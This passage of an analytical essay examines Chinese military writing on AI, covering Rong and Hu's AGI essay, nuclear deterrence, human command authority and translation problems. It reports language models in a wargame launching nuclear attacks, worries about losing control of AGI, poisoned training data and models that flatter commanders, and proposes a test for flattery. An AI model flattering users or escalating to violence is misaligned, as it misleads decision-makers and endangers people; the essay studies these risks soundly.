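Rong and Hu's essay of 21 January 2025 is the most ambitious of these texts. Both men belong to the NDU's College of Joint Operations, and Hu, who held the rank of major general, was the chief designer of the PLA's first large computer wargaming system. Their Chinese text uses the English abbreviation "AGI", so they probably mean human-level AI, although the full Chinese term can also mean general-purpose AI.

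They argue that AGI would do more than improve existing weapons. They concede that cyber weapons disappointed those who expected a revolution, but think AGI is different because it would react faster and know more than people. More importantly, it would speed up scientific and technological progress. This is the best reason in the Chinese texts for expecting an AI lead to grow, since a country with faster research could keep inventing better weapons. The country would still need time and factories to turn those inventions into forces.

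Rong and Hu expect AGI to make fast swarms of autonomous weapons that are "strong in offense and difficult to defend against". If attack is that much easier than defence, a country that waits may lose the forces it needs to respond, so its best defence is to strike first. Its opponent can reason the same way. Even two countries that want peace would then have reason to fear each other, a problem known as a security dilemma.

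The weak point in Rong and Hu's argument is the assumption that AGI would help attackers more than defenders. They assert that speed and numbers would favour the attacker, but do not show why a defender could not have both. A defender could also use AGI to aim interceptors, find hidden drones and redirect its defences within seconds.

Rong and Hu also consider whether AGI might prevent wars. The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars happen when governments misjudge each other's strength or will. AGI could correct some of these mistakes, but Rong and Hu reply that not all wars start this way, and that AGI would create new uncertainties because people cannot predict it or see how it works. They add that good predictions could make leaders overconfident and encourage desperate gambles. They also think it very likely that someone will deploy AGI weapons before the weapons are ready, because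 some countries will be behind others.

The owner of an AGI deterrent would face a difficult choice about who has the authority to fire. Rong and Hu think the weapons would frighten an enemy much less if people kept that authority. If machines had it, people would have entrusted life and death to something with no stake in either. Rong and Hu cite an experiment in which language models playing a wargame suddenly launched nuclear attacks, even from a neutral position. They credit the experiment to Cornell University, apparently because Cornell hosts the website where the paper appeared, but the researchers came from other institutions, including Stanford.

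They worry most about losing control. They cite the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who said he had never seen something more intelligent controlled by something less intelligent, and they ask whether people could control a powerful AGI. If not, building one first would not give a country a reliable military advantage.

Rong and Hu come closest to the idea of guaranteed victory when they write that in an unequal contest the weaker side "may have no opportunity to act at all". They ask, without answering, whether simulations could settle wars before they begin and whether small and weak nations would still have a chance. Elsewhere they write that "human nature", meaning culture, history, behaviour and values, ultimately decides the outcome. That is a reason to doubt that machines alone will decide wars, but it does not explain how a weaker side could survive the first attack.

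They conclude that the most urgent tasks are learning to work with AGI and guarding against an enemy's surprise attack with it. The Chinese word for "surprise attack" (突袭) refers to a sudden military strike, so they fear an actual attack, not only a technical breakthrough in an American laboratory. They worry mainly about what could happen to China if it were unprepared.

The newspaper's editor, Ye Chaoyang, added a calmer afterword. Ye wrote that people tend to overestimate what a technology will do soon and underestimate what it will do later, and that AI developers who thought they were 90 per cent of the way there had often barely passed 10 per cent.

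The essay's translator argues that Hu's standing makes the essay more than futurism, but found no follow-up in later PLA writing, which turned to practical matters such as using the Chinese model DeepSeek. The essay is good evidence that a senior military scientist took AGI seriously and that the CMC's newspaper let him discuss losing control of it, but not that the PLA planned to build AGI or win a war with it.

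### AI and nuclear deterrence

Nuclear weapons are the biggest reason an AI lead might not decide a war between China and the United States. A country that had lost every conventional battle could still destroy its enemy's cities if enough of its nuclear missiles survived. Jia and Wang, civilian scholars at China Foreign Affairs University and Peking University, argued in 2020 that AI would leave this second-strike capability intact for the foreseeable future.

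Their argument relies on the physical limits of sensors and weapons. AI can only analyse what sensors detect, and sensors can detect little of a missile launcher in a mountain tunnel. Drones with conventional explosives cannot destroy a hardened silo, and there will never be enough underwater drones to find every missile submarine in the ocean. Drones could in principle shoot down missiles just after launch, but they would have to be close to launch sites deep inside a large country. Later in flight, the missiles are too fast for drones to intercept.

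The number of missiles matters more than Jia and Wang allow. Suppose an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of finding and destroying each mobile launcher. The chance of destroying all of them is about 82 per cent if there are 20 launchers, but only about 37 per cent if there are 100. These figures assume that the chance of destroying one launcher doesn't depend on what happens to the others. If AI discovered a pattern in how all the crews move, it could expose many launchers at once. Jia and Wang cited an estimate that China had 290 nuclear warheads in 2019, compared with 6,185 for the United States. China has since expanded its arsenal rapidly, which makes a disarming attack harder.

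Other Chinese analysts are more worried, according to Yuan. They fear that American AI could locate launchers on land and at sea, guide precise conventional attacks against them, and improve defences against any surviving missiles. They also expect AI to shorten the time for decisions in a crisis and make the other side's behaviour harder to predict. Yet Yuan finds general confidence that strategic stability will hold, because nuclear powers protect their forces by hardening, hiding and duplicating them. This is close to Jia and Wang's conclusion, though with less certainty about the dangers.

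Jia and Wang go further and argue that AI also makes conventional war between great powers less likely. China and the United States can both destroy the bases, radars and command posts the other's forces depend on, and AI would make these attacks more effective, so each side would expect unacceptable losses. This deterrence works only if both can still hit back after being attacked, and the argument assumes that they have comparable AI. Jia and Wang do not examine what would happen if one country moved far ahead. Their argument also conflicts with Xu and Yang's first-strike reasoning, because better weapons for destroying key nodes could deter an attack or encourage a country to strike first, before its own nodes are destroyed.

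They do acknowledge that a conventional war could become nuclear by accident. They quote an example from Zhao Tong and Li Bin, two nuclear policy specialists, about American underwater drones that threaten both China's attack submarines and the submarines that carry its nuclear missiles. Even if the United States meant to hunt only the attack submarines, China might conclude that its nuclear deterrent was in danger and respond with force. The United States could then mistake that response for aggression and escalate.

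## The human commander and the weaknesses of AI

Most Chinese military writers who expect AI to transform war also think that people will decide who wins it. If they are right, a lead in AI isn't enough to win a war. But their arguments vary in strength, and a minority of articles predict that machines will surpass people.

### People as the decisive factor

The doctrine comes from Mao. In 1938, when Japan had far better weapons than China, he wrote that weapons are important in war but "it is people, not things, that are decisive". Chinese authors have applied this to AI. On 29 November 2017, six weeks after Xi gave a speech calling for faster military intelligentization, Zhang Fengpo published an article, cited by Xie, headlined "Military intelligence must highlight the role of people".

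The theme has remained common. In Pollpeter and Kerrigan's survey, 34 of the 52 articles discussed human-machine teams, and most of the writers gave people the leading role. Zhang (2024), *The “Cans” and “Cannots” of the Military Application of Artificial Intelligence*, discussed both the uses and the limits of AI in the navy's newspaper.

The doctrine is also politically useful. The PLA has long claimed that its soldiers' convictions give it an advantage over richer enemies, and Ma Rongsheng wrote in 2019 that heroism and "indestructible political beliefs" could still help a weaker force win. Pollpeter and Kerrigan point out that AI could make this advantage less valuable, because drones have no beliefs. Officers who run political education therefore have a professional reason to stress the human factor.

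He Lei, Yang Wang and Zuo Wentao argued that even the most advanced weapons need people to invent, build and manage them. This is true but proves little about command, because people also design landmines, which explode without anyone's approval. The need for people also doesn't make an AI lead less valuable, since the country with the best engineers would probably have the best machines.

Li Dapeng and Ma argue more convincingly that war is a conflict between people and aims to influence a human enemy. Destroying 10,000 drones wins a war only if the enemy's leaders give in or can no longer resist. Rong and Hu's 2025 essay, *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, similarly concludes that even a bloodless war would force an enemy to submit. Winning battles with better AI therefore might not end a war, though machines might still be able to do all the fighting.

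Li Xu, writing in *Qiushi* in October 2019, emphasised creativity. Li considered war an art as well as a science, and thought machines might calculate better but people would still be better at devising stratagems, seizing opportunities and acting unpredictably. In Li's view, machines could not imitate the flexible tactics the PLA had used to defeat stronger armies. Li also thought people would be better at finding the "Achilles heel" of an enemy's intelligent weapons.

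The argument from creativity is the most likely to become outdated. In its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, AlphaGo played a move that some expert commentators at first took for a mistake and later admired. Go is much simpler than war, but the move showed that a machine can surprise experts with a good idea. Some Chinese authors limit their claims to the present, writing that *current* AI cannot completely replace people, according to NDU Press (2025), the publisher of the American National Defense University.

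### Who answers for a decision

According to Lim, a 2025 *PLA Daily* article argued that only a human commander can bear the risk and responsibility of war. This argument doesn't depend on how capable AI is. A military court can punish an officer who orders an unlawful attack, but punishing a program would be meaningless.

Writing about the legal side of military AI in 2018, Chen Cong argued that responsibility depends on the AI's role. If AI only provides information and predictions, the commander is responsible for what follows. If people make the decisions in a team with machines, they answer for human errors. In air defence, where a system may have to fire before anyone can approve, Chen held the system's developer liable. Wu Jiaxi and Qiao Pu feared that sharing responsibility among so many people would weaken everyone's sense of guilt.

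Responsibility requires a person who can be held to account, but that person does not have to approve every shot. An officer who orders a minefield is responsible for it without choosing who steps on the mines. Approval can also become a formality. If software recommends 300 strikes in an hour and one commander must approve them all, the commander has an average of 12 seconds to judge each one.

Pollpeter and Kerrigan describe a 2018 Chinese position paper for the United Nations that supported banning only lethal weapons that operate without any human control, and opposed restrictions on developing AI. They conclude that China's position would allow the vast majority of autonomous weapons.

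### The minority view and the battlefield singularity

Pollpeter and Kerrigan also found a minority who expected machines to take over. Dong Jianmin wrote that the battlefield would change so rapidly that "the human brain can no longer quickly accommodate and efficiently process" it. Li Minghai expected roles to reverse, with people supporting machines' decisions, and thought learning like AlphaGo's would eventually take people out of the loop. Chen Xiaonan and Cong Hanwen imagined weapons with "higher-level AI" that would coordinate operations, set the pace of battle and make decisions alone.

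Pollpeter and Kerrigan rely mainly on five articles for the minority view. They also cite four of these, by Li Minghai, Dong, Chai Shan and He Lei, in support of the case for people, so the minority is not a separate school. He Lei, for example, wanted machines to replace people wherever possible, but kept people behind the scenes as commanders and staff officers. Much of the disagreement is about which decisions machines should make, and when.

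The usual terms for these arrangements describe a person's position relative to the machine's OODA loop:

| Position | What the person does | Chinese example |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Approves each action | Li Xu wanted commanders at every level to make decisions personally |
| On the loop | Supervises and can intervene | Chen Hanghui expected people to keep final authority without taking part in each decision |
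| Out of the loop | Has no part in the action | Chen Xiaonan and Cong Hanwen expected advanced weapons to decide alone |

In 2019, Dong Wei and Gao Kai proposed that people choose the targets, assign the missions and define success, and that the weapons then scout, strike and assess the damage by themselves. Iida expects humans and AI to share the work at headquarters too, where PLA writers assume that AI and human officers will normally make decisions together and compensate for each other's weaknesses.

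Chen Hanghui is also the source of the best-known phrase in this debate, the "battlefield singularity" (奇点), the point at which people can no longer keep pace with combat between machines. Kania's 2017 report made the phrase widely known by using it as its title, and attributed the idea to "certain PLA thinkers". However, the endnotes to the report's main discussion of the idea lead to a single article by Chen, of the Nanjing Army Command College. It appeared on China Military Online on 18 March 2016, three days after AlphaGo's last game against Lee.

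Chen's prediction of a singularity was less extreme than the phrase suggests. In Kania's summary, machines become the main fighters, while people remain planners, administrators and commanders with ultimate authority. The National Interest's *China’s Scary Vision of Future Warfare* quoted Kania on the singularity, but its headline continued "Humans Are Obsolete", which contradicts Chen's account. The American analyst Paul Scharre, who wrote the preface to Kania's report, later adopted the idea. His *Hyperwar*, an extract from the book *Four Battlegrounds*, describes the singularity as a possible future for any military that uses AI.

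Whether people can keep pace depends on the task. A missile that appears 30 kilometres from a ship and travels at one kilometre a second arrives in 30 seconds, which is why navies already automate much of their missile defence. A fleet sailing at 20 knots needs about three and a half hours to cross the narrowest part of the Taiwan Strait, so its commanders have time to think. A singularity may therefore already exist in missile defence while still being far off in campaign command. An AI lead is worth most in the fastest tasks, where people also have the least chance to correct a bad program.

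The PLA's habits could lead it to rely more on AI or less. Kania describes a tendency to concentrate authority at the top, including "skip-echelon command" (越级指挥), in which senior officers bypass the chain of command to direct small units. Leaders who distrust their subordinates might prefer a machine's advice, or they might be just as reluctant to give a machine authority. The Party also has reasons to be cautious about AI. In 2017 the Chinese company Tencent shut down two chatbots after they criticised the Party.

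Marxism does not settle whether human commanders will stay in control. Engels wrote that technology overrides commanders, in a passage that *PLA Daily* quoted in October 2026. If he was right, officers may delegate more to machines than they intended, because an enemy who delegates more acts faster.

### What Lim's count shows

Lim's study of *PLA Daily* is the best evidence of how consistently the PLA defends the human commander. Lim selected about 57,000 articles on AI, command or Party control from the full collection of more than 145,000, then used combinations of Chinese keywords and nearby phrases to identify their themes. Lim counted an article as affirming the commander's authority if it explicitly gave a person the final decision or the responsibility for it, in phrases such as "the commander decides".

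| Articles in *PLA Daily* | 2018 | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems | 967 | 2,513 | 2.6-fold |
| Assert the commander's final authority over AI | 45 | 153 | 3.4-fold |
| Link AI to data quality or training data | 9 | 77 | 8.6-fold |

Articles asserting the commander's authority increased faster than AI coverage as a whole, rising from 4.7 to 6.1 per cent of the AI articles. But the number of articles linking AI to command also roughly tripled, so most of the increase probably reflects a growing interest in command. The figures show that the newspaper continued to assert the commander's authority despite the enthusiasm for AI, but they are weaker evidence that it has become more insistent.

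Lim acknowledges the limits of keyword searches, which count how often a framing appears but do not interpret each article closely. A search for "human-in-the-loop", one of Lim's phrases, could also find an article about an American weapon or one predicting that people will leave the loop. Lim writes that the idea of AI replacing commanders gets "almost no support" in the newspaper but gives no count of articles that favour it. Four of the five articles that Pollpeter and Kerrigan cite for the minority view appeared in *PLA Daily* during the years Lim studied, so the newspaper did sometimes print such predictions.

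The count shows what the CMC will commit itself to in public, but not what officers believe or what they would do if an enemy's machines were acting faster than theirs. Officers also have an interest in defending the commander's authority because, as Lim notes, doing so protects the standing of the officer corps against both politicians and algorithms. Articles that defended this authority in operational terms outnumbered those that invoked Party control by more than 20 to one, but Lim warns that this ratio doesn't measure the writers' motives.

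Publications aimed at specialists can be bolder. Sizov reports that in August 2026 Major General Zhu argued in *China Military Science* for using AI to automate decisions in real time. Lim also sees a tension in practice, because Xi's purges have removed experienced commanders while the PLA continues to call such commanders irreplaceable. Exercises in which officers overruled their software, or the permissions built into that software, would be better evidence than any newspaper, but outsiders rarely see either.

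### The weaknesses of AI

Chinese military writers now write quite openly about AI's technical problems. In November 2026 *PLA Daily* published *透视智能化作战指挥的不确定性* ("A close look at uncertainty in intelligentized command"), which argues that AI has made the battlefield more transparent, but that uncertainty remains in every link of the command chain and is now harder to see. A December essay, *在拥抱智能中有效驾驭智能* ("Controlling AI effectively while embracing it"), likewise warns commanders that AI brings risks along with its benefits.

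Uncertainty is hard to see partly because AI systems are opaque. According to Pollpeter and Kerrigan, Luo Fengqi wrote in *PLA Daily* in 2020 that systems based on deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, have inherent defects in "interpretability and credibility". Rong and Hu expected a thick "artificial intelligence fog" to add to the ordinary confusion of war.

A commander who can't tell good advice from bad may waste a lead in AI. Suppose an army's software is right 90 per cent of the time and its staff 70 per cent, and the commander follows each half the time, choosing more or less at random. The army then makes the right decision 80 per cent of the time. A rival that always follows software that is right 82 per cent of the time does slightly better. But always following the software is dangerous, because an enemy who learns how it fails can exploit it.

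Among AI's weaknesses, Chinese military writers discuss poor data the most. Lim found about 340 articles that link AI to data problems, including 71 in the first half of 2026. The articles warn, for example, that a model trained on skewed data may direct fire at secondary targets, and that narrow training data produces models with "high score, low ability", which do well in tests but badly in practice. Deliberately poisoned data causes similar errors and is harder to detect.

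The army's own reports can also be false. The phrase "data fabrication" (数据造假) appeared six times in *PLA Daily* in 2025 and 24 times in the first half of 2026. At the end of 2025, the CMC issued disciplinary rules against "fabricated training results". But Lim found no article that connected officers' incentives to exaggerate with the data used to train military AI. Perhaps the PLA has overlooked the problem, or perhaps nobody is allowed to publish anything about it.

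False reports would harm planning software most. If a brigade claims that 90 of its 100 vehicles are ready when only 60 are, even the best algorithm may give it a mission that needs 80. Lim notes that systems trained mainly on sensor data, such as those that recognise targets or track submarines, are much less exposed to this problem. A lead in AI models is therefore more likely to help an army find ships than judge its own readiness. A rival with weaker AI but more honest officers could judge its readiness more accurately.

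AI can also be brittle: it works well in familiar conditions and fails in new ones. Luo wrote that AI could solve problems only within a specific range and might respond badly to new weapons or tactics. Luo was judging the AI of 2020, and language models now handle a far wider range of tasks. But an enemy can still deliberately do something that the training data did not include. Brittleness therefore makes a lead in AI less durable, because a weaker side may need only one unfamiliar tactic to cancel it for a while. The leader's best protection is to retrain its models quickly, which again depends on data from the fighting.

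Intelligent systems need electricity, networks and command centres, and Luo and others expected enemies to attack all three with missiles, jamming, electromagnetic pulses and cyberattacks. Such attacks would do more harm to an army that has forgotten how to fight without AI than to one that never had it.

Shared software also creates a risk that every headquarters will make the same mistake. Suppose ten headquarters use ten unrelated programs, each with a 10 per cent chance of mistaking a decoy fleet for the real one. The chance that all ten make the mistake is one in ten billion. If they all use the same program and see the same data, the chance is one in ten. Giving every headquarters the best model may improve the average decision while making it much more likely that they all fail together.

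The most recent worry is flattery, in which models bend the facts to suit a user. *PLA Daily* warned about it in June 2026. According to Liu, the article blamed developers' training methods, including the use of human feedback. Many developers reward a model for answers that people rate highly, and people often like to hear that they are right. The article warned that flattery could affect intelligence, wargames and command by enclosing commanders in "information cocoons", confirming choices they had already made and hiding the alternatives.

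Flattery would be especially harmful in one use that Chinese authors recommend. NDU Press describes their proposals for AI to predict how likely a commander's chosen action is to succeed and to suggest changes to risky plans. A flattering model would overstate the chances of the plan the commander prefers. Giving the commander the final decision would offer little protection, because the commander's own preference causes the error. A more capable model might make the problem worse by finding more convincing reasons to agree.

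A staff could check a model for flattery by asking it about the same landing plan twice, saying once that the general favours the plan and once that the general has doubts. If the predicted chance of success changes, the general's opinion is affecting the prediction. An army that runs such checks on an average model may make better decisions than one that trusts a superior model without them.

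## How the Chinese terms were translated

Most foreign readers know Chinese writing on intelligentized warfare only in translation. Translators added some of the strongest wording in the English versions and softened other claims. Both kinds of error affect whether Chinese writers seem to say that a lead in AI decides wars.

The PLA's own English translations cause some of the difficulty. According to the China Aerospace Studies Institute's *PLA Terms and Concepts*, Chinese military dictionaries often give an English equivalent with no explanation, and the PLA translates the same term in several ways. One word for training (培训) appears as "cultivation and training", "development training" and "training". Even a standard translation can mislead. A Chinese air force *zhongdui* (中队), usually translated as "squadron", has two to five aircraft, while an American squadron has 15 to 24. An American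 reader told that three Chinese squadrons had moved to an airfield near Taiwan might picture 45 to 72 aircraft instead of 6 to 15.

### Intelligentized, intelligent or smart

In 智能化, the first two characters mean intelligence, in the sense of the ability to think, and the third works like "-ize". The same two characters end the Chinese term for AI, 人工智能, so a Chinese reader sees the connection at once. English readers easily miss it, because China's official translators have used two ordinary adjectives:

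| Document | What 智能化 describes | Official English |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 white paper | Weapons | "smart" |
| 2017 congress report | The military | "intelligent" |
| 2019 white paper | Weapons and warfare | "intelligent" |
| 2022 congress report | The PLA's development | "smart technologies" |
| 2022 congress report | Warfare and combat capabilities | "intelligent" |

Someone comparing only the English versions of the 2015 and 2019 white papers might mistake a change in translation for a change in Chinese ideas about weapons.

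"Smart" is the most misleading choice. English speakers have called guided bombs "smart" since the Vietnam War, and PLA theory assigns precision weapons to informatized, not intelligentized, warfare. "Intelligent warfare" reads more naturally but can suggest that the war is fought wisely. "AI-enabled" is the clearest for a general reader, but it implies that AI only improves existing forces, a view some Chinese writers reject. In *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng argue against treating AI as a technology that merely "enables" (赋能). The essay's translator traces that word to Chinese policy on the digital economy.

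Kania used "intelligentized" alongside "informatized" in her 2017 report. She later explained that she wanted to match some of the official translations in authoritative journals such as *China Military Science*. She listed "intelligencization", "smartification" and "AI-ification" as alternatives and said she was open to debate. She also said that the Chinese term is hard to define and that PLA authors use it inconsistently. Her reason is only moderately strong, since official translators disagree. A better argument for "intelligentized" is that it keeps the parallel with "mechanized" and "informatized", and its awkwardness helps readers recognize it as a technical term.

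### Intelligence supremacy

The three characters of 制智权 mean control, intelligence and power. A literal English translation can therefore be mistaken for a reference to espionage. For example, the English version of Iida's paper translates the headline of Dong Jianmin's February 2019 article on overloaded commanders as "Future Wars Will Be Fought to Capture the Dominance of Intelligence".

Iida's Japanese original keeps the Chinese term from another of Dong's articles, but the English version translates it as "cognitive supremacy". This avoids suggesting espionage but suggests the cognitive domain instead. The translation suits Dong's sentence, which is about controlling an enemy's thoughts, but an English reader can't tell that Dong was using the same term as writers who discuss faster data processing.

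"Supremacy" may also be too strong a translation. Western air forces distinguish air superiority, which lets them operate without prohibitive interference, from air supremacy, which leaves the enemy unable to interfere effectively. The Chinese ending 权 covers both degrees. An author who calls for 制智权 may mean only that a force should think better than the enemy for long enough to win a battle.

### The winning mechanism

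In 制胜机理, 制胜 means to win or secure victory, and 机理 is also a scientific word for how something works, such as a disease or a chemical reaction. "Winning mechanism" is an accurate translation, but in English it can sound like a device that always wins, much as "a winning formula" does. The Chinese term doesn't imply that. A military theorist can explain how faster decisions win battles even though they sometimes don't, just as a doctor can explain how a virus causes pneumonia even though most people who catch it recover.

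In a January 2019 *PLA Daily* article, Li Minghai asks where the winning mechanism *has changed* (变在哪里). The Japanese original of Iida's paper leaves out the character for "change" (变), so Li seems to ask where the winning mechanism is, as though searching for the secret of victory. The English version translates the question correctly.

Iida's English version also softens a claim by translating Li Fenglei's slogan 算法致胜 (roughly "algorithms bring victory") as "game of algorithms". The word for "game" (博弈) comes from a different slogan, Li Minghai's 算法博弈, which China Brief discussed in 2019. Iida restores some of the force by explaining that superior algorithms determine who wins. Even so, a four-character slogan is weak evidence that Li Fenglei thought this would be true of every war.

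### High ground and disruption

A 制高点 is a piece of high ground from which an army can control the land around it. Kania's translation, "commanding heights", is close, but some English readers will think of Lenin, who used the phrase for the industries a socialist state had to control. In February 2025 Gao Wen, the head of a Chinese state laboratory, called AI the "strategic commanding height in great power competition", as translated in ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*. The metaphor implies that AI is very important but not sufficient for victory, since an army on a hill can see and shoot further, but its enemy can still go round the hill or take it.

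In Iida's English version of a 2017 article, Wang Li, who worked at a research institute of a state-owned electronics company, says that whoever achieves a technological breakthrough first will be able to "maintain the dominant position in future wars". In the Japanese version, whoever breaks through first will be able to control the key ground, with Wang's own term, 制高点, in brackets. The Japanese has no equivalent of "maintain", so the English version seems to have added the idea that an early leader stays ahead, which is essential to the case for a decisive AI lead.

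颠覆性 literally means "able to overturn". In writing about technology, it is the standard Chinese word for "disruptive", the business term for an innovation that displaces established products. Chinese law also uses 颠覆 for the crime of subverting state power, so a careless translator or a computer program may produce "subversive technology", which sounds like a tool for toppling governments. Iida's Japanese original uses 破壊的, which means "disruptive" in this context but literally means "destructive", so a translation from the Japanese could turn a change in warfare into a threat of destruction. The English version of the paper correctly uses "disruptive".

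Rong and Hu use 颠覆性 in the sentence AGI的颠覆性其实完全不同, translated here as "AGI's disruptiveness is in fact completely different." They are contrasting AGI with technology that merely "enables". "AGI's subversive power is on another level" would be wrong because it adds the idea of subversion and turns a difference in kind into a difference in strength.

### The wrong characters in Iida's paper

The printed Chinese characters that readers often use to check a translation can also be wrong. In the first sentence of the introduction to Iida's English version, "informatized warfare" is followed by the characters 智能化战争, which mean "intelligentized warfare". The Japanese original has the correct term, 信息化, as does the next page of the English version.

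This slip could mislead a careful reader who relies on the Chinese characters, although the English wording gets the history right. Such a reader could conclude that the debate about intelligentized warfare began several years before it did, or that the two forms of warfare are the same. A researcher who searched for the characters in a database of articles from 2012 would find little and might decide that Iida was wrong about the whole debate.

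The ordinary Japanese word for "information", 情報, uses the characters that mean secret intelligence in Chinese (情报). A Chinese reader might therefore think that 情報化戦争 means a war of spies. Iida's original avoids this confusion by adding the Chinese term in brackets.

### One sentence translated two ways

Li Minghai's sentence about algorithms is one of the boldest in the Chinese texts, so its translation matters. Taiwan's defence ministry published a Chinese translation of the China Brief article that quotes it, and the wording there may differ slightly from Li's own. In simplified characters, the core of the sentence is 掌握算法优势的一方，能……实现"未战而先胜". It can become two quite different claims in English:

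| Chinese | Cautious version | Alarming version |
|---|---|---|
| 掌握算法优势的一方 | The side with an advantage in algorithms | Whoever dominates algorithms |
| 能 | can | will |
| 实现"未战而先胜" | achieve "victory before battle" | win without fighting |

The Chinese wording supports the cautious version. 优势 means an advantage, which may be small, and 能 means "can". The phrase 未战而先胜 literally means "not yet fought but already victorious". It resembles Sun Tzu's remark that a victorious army first wins and then seeks battle, meaning it prepares so well that the fighting only confirms the result. This differs from his better-known ideal of subduing the enemy without fighting. The wording in Pollpeter and Kerrigan's summary, "winning without fighting", is probably too strong, because Li may have expected a battle to follow.

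A translator shouldn't weaken the sentence further. "An advantage in algorithms might help" would be wrong, since Li attaches no probability to the claim.

In a speech to the Politburo in April 2025, Xi told China to 占领先机、赢得优势 in AI. Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, translates this as "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage", and elsewhere as "gaining the upper hand and securing an advantage". 先机 means an early opportunity, and nothing in the phrase means "decisive". Xi was calling for a head start, but a reader who saw only the first translation might think he had said that AI would settle the competition between China and the United States.

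### AGI or general-purpose AI

The longest dispute concerns 通用人工智能. Since 通用 means "general" or "for common use", the phrase can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, which handles many kinds of task without necessarily matching human ability. The difference matters because a government that funds AGI is trying to build human-level machines, while one that funds general-purpose AI may only want better office software and factory robots.

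Johnson reads the term as AGI. He traces it through the State Council's 2017 AI plan, a Beijing research institute founded in 2020, measures the city issued in 2023 and a Shanghai programme of April 2025. He concludes that AGI had become an explicit policy goal. Some of his other evidence does not contain the term. He acknowledges that Xi did not use it in a 2018 speech on AI, but argues that the speech presupposed the goal of AGI.

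The Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh had already pointed out the ambiguity in June 2025, in his paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. According to the translator's introduction to *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, he found little evidence that China's leaders were directing an effort to build AGI. But he also said he had no insight into the defence sector, so his paper cannot establish what the PLA means by the term.

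Chan (2026), in *Does China care about AGI?*, prefers to translate the Chinese term as "general-purpose AI" in most official texts. He points out that the 2017 plan uses the term only once, in passing, and that the 2023 Beijing measures are about ordinary support for computing, data and models. The official summary of a 2023 Politburo meeting also contained the term. *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, later explained it by contrast with specialised AI (专用人工智能), which can do only specific tasks.

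The newspaper's explanation of general AI is more ambiguous than Chan suggests. In Chan's own translation, the newspaper goes on to say that general AI is "also known as strong AI" and can reason from one case to another as people do. "Strong AI" usually means something close to AGI. But the article's example is a system that combines text, images and speech and applies what it has learned to new tasks, which existing models can do.

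The projects officials fund can be a better guide to a term's meaning than a dictionary. ChinaTalk describes a funding round in which China's industry ministry listed 通用人工智能 as a priority. The projects aimed to set up data centres with only 1,024 graphics processors, when American companies were building clusters of about 100,000, so "general-purpose AI" is the more sensible translation there. The Beijing institute, by contrast, studies agents with core human cognitive abilities, so "AGI" fits. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* also uses "AGI" when describing researchers in Wuhan, and defines it in terms of human skills. Chan is more convincing on national policy, and Johnson on some of the laboratories.

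The translator of Rong and Hu's essay thinks that much of Johnson's evidence fits the general-purpose reading better, but that this essay refers to human-level AI. Rong and Hu write out 通用人工智能 once and then use the English letters "AGI". The letters come from an English-language debate about human-level AI and do not have the Chinese term's other meaning of general-purpose AI. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek, used them in the same way in 2024 when he said "Our destination is AGI" (我们目的地是AGI). The newspaper's note above the essay also supports the human-level reading, since it describes AGI as intelligence on a par with that of humans.

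But Rong and Hu are not entirely consistent. They also call large language models a representative form of AGI, although such models were already in wide use in January 2025. They were clearly thinking about human-level AI, but they did not clearly distinguish it from the software available at the time.

### Who chooses what to translate

American institutions do much of the translation. The best known for military texts is the China Aerospace Studies Institute, the US Air Force's research centre on China, which publishes the series *In Their Own Words*. The institute combines expert translators with machine translation and works with the Naval War College's China Maritime Studies Institute, the translation group Project Everest and the research company BluePath Labs. It says that the Party and the PLA regard Chinese characters as their "first cipher", a way to hide their thinking from the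 West. That description fits this debate poorly, because part of it takes place in a public newspaper, though the language does keep many foreign analysts from following it.

The China Aerospace Studies Institute (CASI) looks for "thoughtful, clearly articulated, authoritative" texts about how to fight. This favours books such as *Science of Campaigns*, which CASI has translated and which nearly all PLA officers in senior academies study. Such books show what officers learn, but they leave out most of the arguments in newspapers and journals. Without a translation, even a major book can have little influence abroad. In *New Book China’s Evolving Military Strategy Charts Major Developments*, CIRA complained that many Western analysts underused a new edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, partly because it had no English version.

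CSET, at Georgetown University, concentrates on technology. Its translations include a local government's plan for sharing technology between civilian and military industry, a Chinese defence agency's list of emerging technologies, a draft law on export controls and rules for recruiting foreign experts. Anyone can request a translation, but CSET may refuse, give some requests priority or limit who sees the result. The collection covers how China acquires technology in much more depth than how officers think a battle would go.

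Other programmes select texts more for political insight. The project Interpret: China, at the American research organisation CSIS, considers an author's position, how often others cite the text, and whether it shows the range of debate or the official line. It also acknowledges that translation often requires subjective judgement. The Center for Strategic Translation adds glossaries and commentaries for readers who do not know Chinese politics. Tanner Greer, the Center's director, argues in City Journal's *Parsing China* that published documents matter more now because foreigners cannot enter most Chinese archives and officials no longer grant interviews.

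The choice of which articles to translate can mislead English readers even if every translation is accurate. Suppose 100 Chinese articles discuss AI in command, and ten of them predict that machines will replace commanders. If translators choose five of those ten because they are striking, and five of the other 90, half of the translated articles will make that prediction, although only a tenth of the Chinese articles do.

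Rong and Hu's essay appeared in a *PLA Daily* column on intelligentized warfare that had run for more than 70 instalments by April 2023. A specialist blog published a partial translation with errors in January 2026, a year after the essay appeared, and the complete translation came later. The essay is about AGI, which makes it unusually interesting to American readers but unrepresentative of the column.

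Researchers can reduce this bias by choosing a whole body of texts before they know what is in it. CSET studied 58 journal articles from 2016 to 2020 by PLA officers, defence engineers and academics, many of whom worked on AI. It looked beyond leaders' speeches and official plans, which it considered poor indicators of how AI was developing in practice.

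## How Western analysts read the texts

Western analysts generally agree that Chinese military writers expect AI to transform war. They disagree about how new these ideas are, how much the writers took from the United States, and how much the PLA will put into practice. In the best-known studies, the word "decisive" is usually the analyst's own rather than a quotation from a Chinese author.

### Six readings compared

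Kania opened the discussion in 2017 with *Battlefield Singularity*. Dahm's *Chinese Debates on the Military Utility of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) focused on the arguments among PLA officers. In 2021 the American research organisation CSBA published Noon and Bassler's article on a Chinese "leap ahead", and the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which the US Congress had created to advise on the technology, delivered its final report. Puranen and Kukkola compared Chinese and Russian thinking in December 2025. The Pentagon also reports on China's military every year.

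| Reading | Main sources | Method | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
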